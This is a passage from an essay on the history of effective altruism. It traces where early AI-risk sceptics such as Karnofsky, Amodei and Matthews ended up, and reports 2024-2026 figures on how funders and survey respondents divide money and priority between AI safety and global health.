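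Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, study the AI safety field rather than the charity movement. They describe how overlapping groups of effective altruists and students of existential risk merged into one community, and argue that its web forums, career advice, forecasts and prize competitions sustain both its membership and its beliefs. This helps explain how a small field sustained itself once it had money. It is less helpful in explaining Karnofsky's position, since he had read the forums for years and still told people not to donate.

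Gleiberman's account does not fit Karnofsky either, though it fits some other leaders. The leaders did not all follow the same path, so a history based on any one of them will be wrong about some of the others.

### What became of the sceptics

Karnofsky had almost stopped working on GiveWell by early 2017, when GiveWell announced that he would move to Open Philanthropy full-time. He left Open Philanthropy in April 2024 and later joined Anthropic. His GiveWell co-founder, Elie Hassenfeld, stayed at GiveWell, which still directs all its money to global health. The two founders ended up working on opposite sides of the choice that had divided the movement, though this is not evidence of what Hassenfeld thinks about AI.

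Dario Amodei, who told Tallinn in 2011 that there might be no bomb to defuse, now runs Anthropic. He had also supported poverty charities. Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, mentions that he took Giving What We Can's pledge as a student, when it still covered only people in developing countries. Amodei's position changed less than it appears, because the research he proposed in 2016 avoided the concepts he had doubted in 2011. He had found work he considered useful, but that did not mean he had decided the Institute had been right.

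Peter Hurford, now Peter Wildeford, went on to run the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. In his 2013 essay, he had left room for this change by saying that he looked forward to funding speculative causes once they were better proven. He also helped produce the surveys that recorded other members changing their views. One reader who still sympathized with the essay searched his later posts for the point where he changed his mind, couldn't find it, and asked him when and why it had happened.

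In October 2025, Roush reported in *Vox senior correspondent Matthews is departing* that Matthews was leaving Vox after twelve years to join Open Philanthropy, the funder whose interest in AI had once worried him. He had never been hostile to effective altruism as a whole. While at Vox, he said in an EA Forum discussion that he cared a lot about persuading readers of the movement's core ideas, including the importance of future people. He wrote in 2026 that he had been wrong to dismiss AI, but he doesn't make grants for AI safety. Berger's letter lists him among the staff of the Abundance and Growth Fund, which works on economic growth.

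These four are a misleading sample, because people seldom have a reason to write about their views unless those views change. Thorstad has continued to publish objections to the case for existential risk work. Kaufman withdrew part of his 2015 argument, mainly the part about whether research was worth funding. The 13 survey respondents who dropped AI from first place between 2015 and 2017 wrote no essays explaining why.

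### Money and members in 2025 and 2026

Moore, who works at Giving What We Can, estimates that more than 70 organizations connected with effective giving moved about $2 billion in 2025. The division by cause is rough, and Moore made it with help from Anthropic's model Claude. The figures for catastrophic risks include engineered diseases and other dangers as well as AI:

| Source of the money | Amount | Global health | Catastrophic risks |
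|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | about $1 billion | 35% | 50% |
| GiveWell | about $490 million | 100% | 0% |
| All the others | about $490 million | 40% | 20% |
| Total | about $2 billion | 50% | 30% |

Global health was still well ahead of AI in overall funding, but at Coefficient Giving AI had roughly caught up by 2025. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The 2025 figure was about the same as its spending on global health that year. It expected to commit over $1 billion to AI in 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a smaller funder financed largely by Tallinn, devoted about 86 per cent of its 2025 grants to AI, according to *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* (2025).

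The money for AI does not seem to have been taken from the poor. Jacco (2025), in *Historical EA Funding Data 2025 Update*, first thought it had, but withdrew some of the post's conclusions when readers supplied fuller figures. These showed that GiveWell's funding had held steady, though it had not grown as fast as the total. GiveWell's funding has since grown very quickly. *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (GiveWell, 2026) reports $418 million in grants for 2025 and expects to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving made the $1 billion commitment, having earlier promised GiveWell $175 million for the year. It has also announced a $276 million grant, made jointly with GiveWell, for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which it described as its largest ever. Its largest grant for AI safety was $160 million.

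The totals show that spending on both causes rose, but a poverty charity may still have received less than it would have from a funder that cared only about global health.

Members have moved further towards AI than donors have. Poverty was still the most popular cause in the 2018 survey, according to Rethink Priorities, the research group that now analyses the results. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss, 2025) reports that, of about 1,850 respondents, 35 per cent rated AI a top priority and 30 per cent gave global health and poverty that rating. The two causes had about the same average rating. Respondents could give more than one cause the top rating, so these percentages aren't directly comparable with those from 2015, when respondents chose a single top cause.

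Members' priorities varied more with their involvement in the movement than with their age, sex or year of joining. Pedersen and Moss asked respondents to divide the movement's resources among broad groups of causes. Highly engaged members gave 39 per cent to the long-term future, a category that included catastrophic risks, and 30 per cent to people alive now. Less engaged members gave 30 per cent to the long-term future and 46 per cent to people alive now.

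Donors other than Coefficient Giving, the movement's largest funder, give even more of their money to traditional causes. Moore estimates that about 70 per cent of it in 2025 went to global health, the kind of charity GiveWell was recommending in 2013, and about 10 per cent to all catastrophic risks combined. Roughly 86,000 people gave through these organizations that year, though anyone who used two of them may be counted twice.
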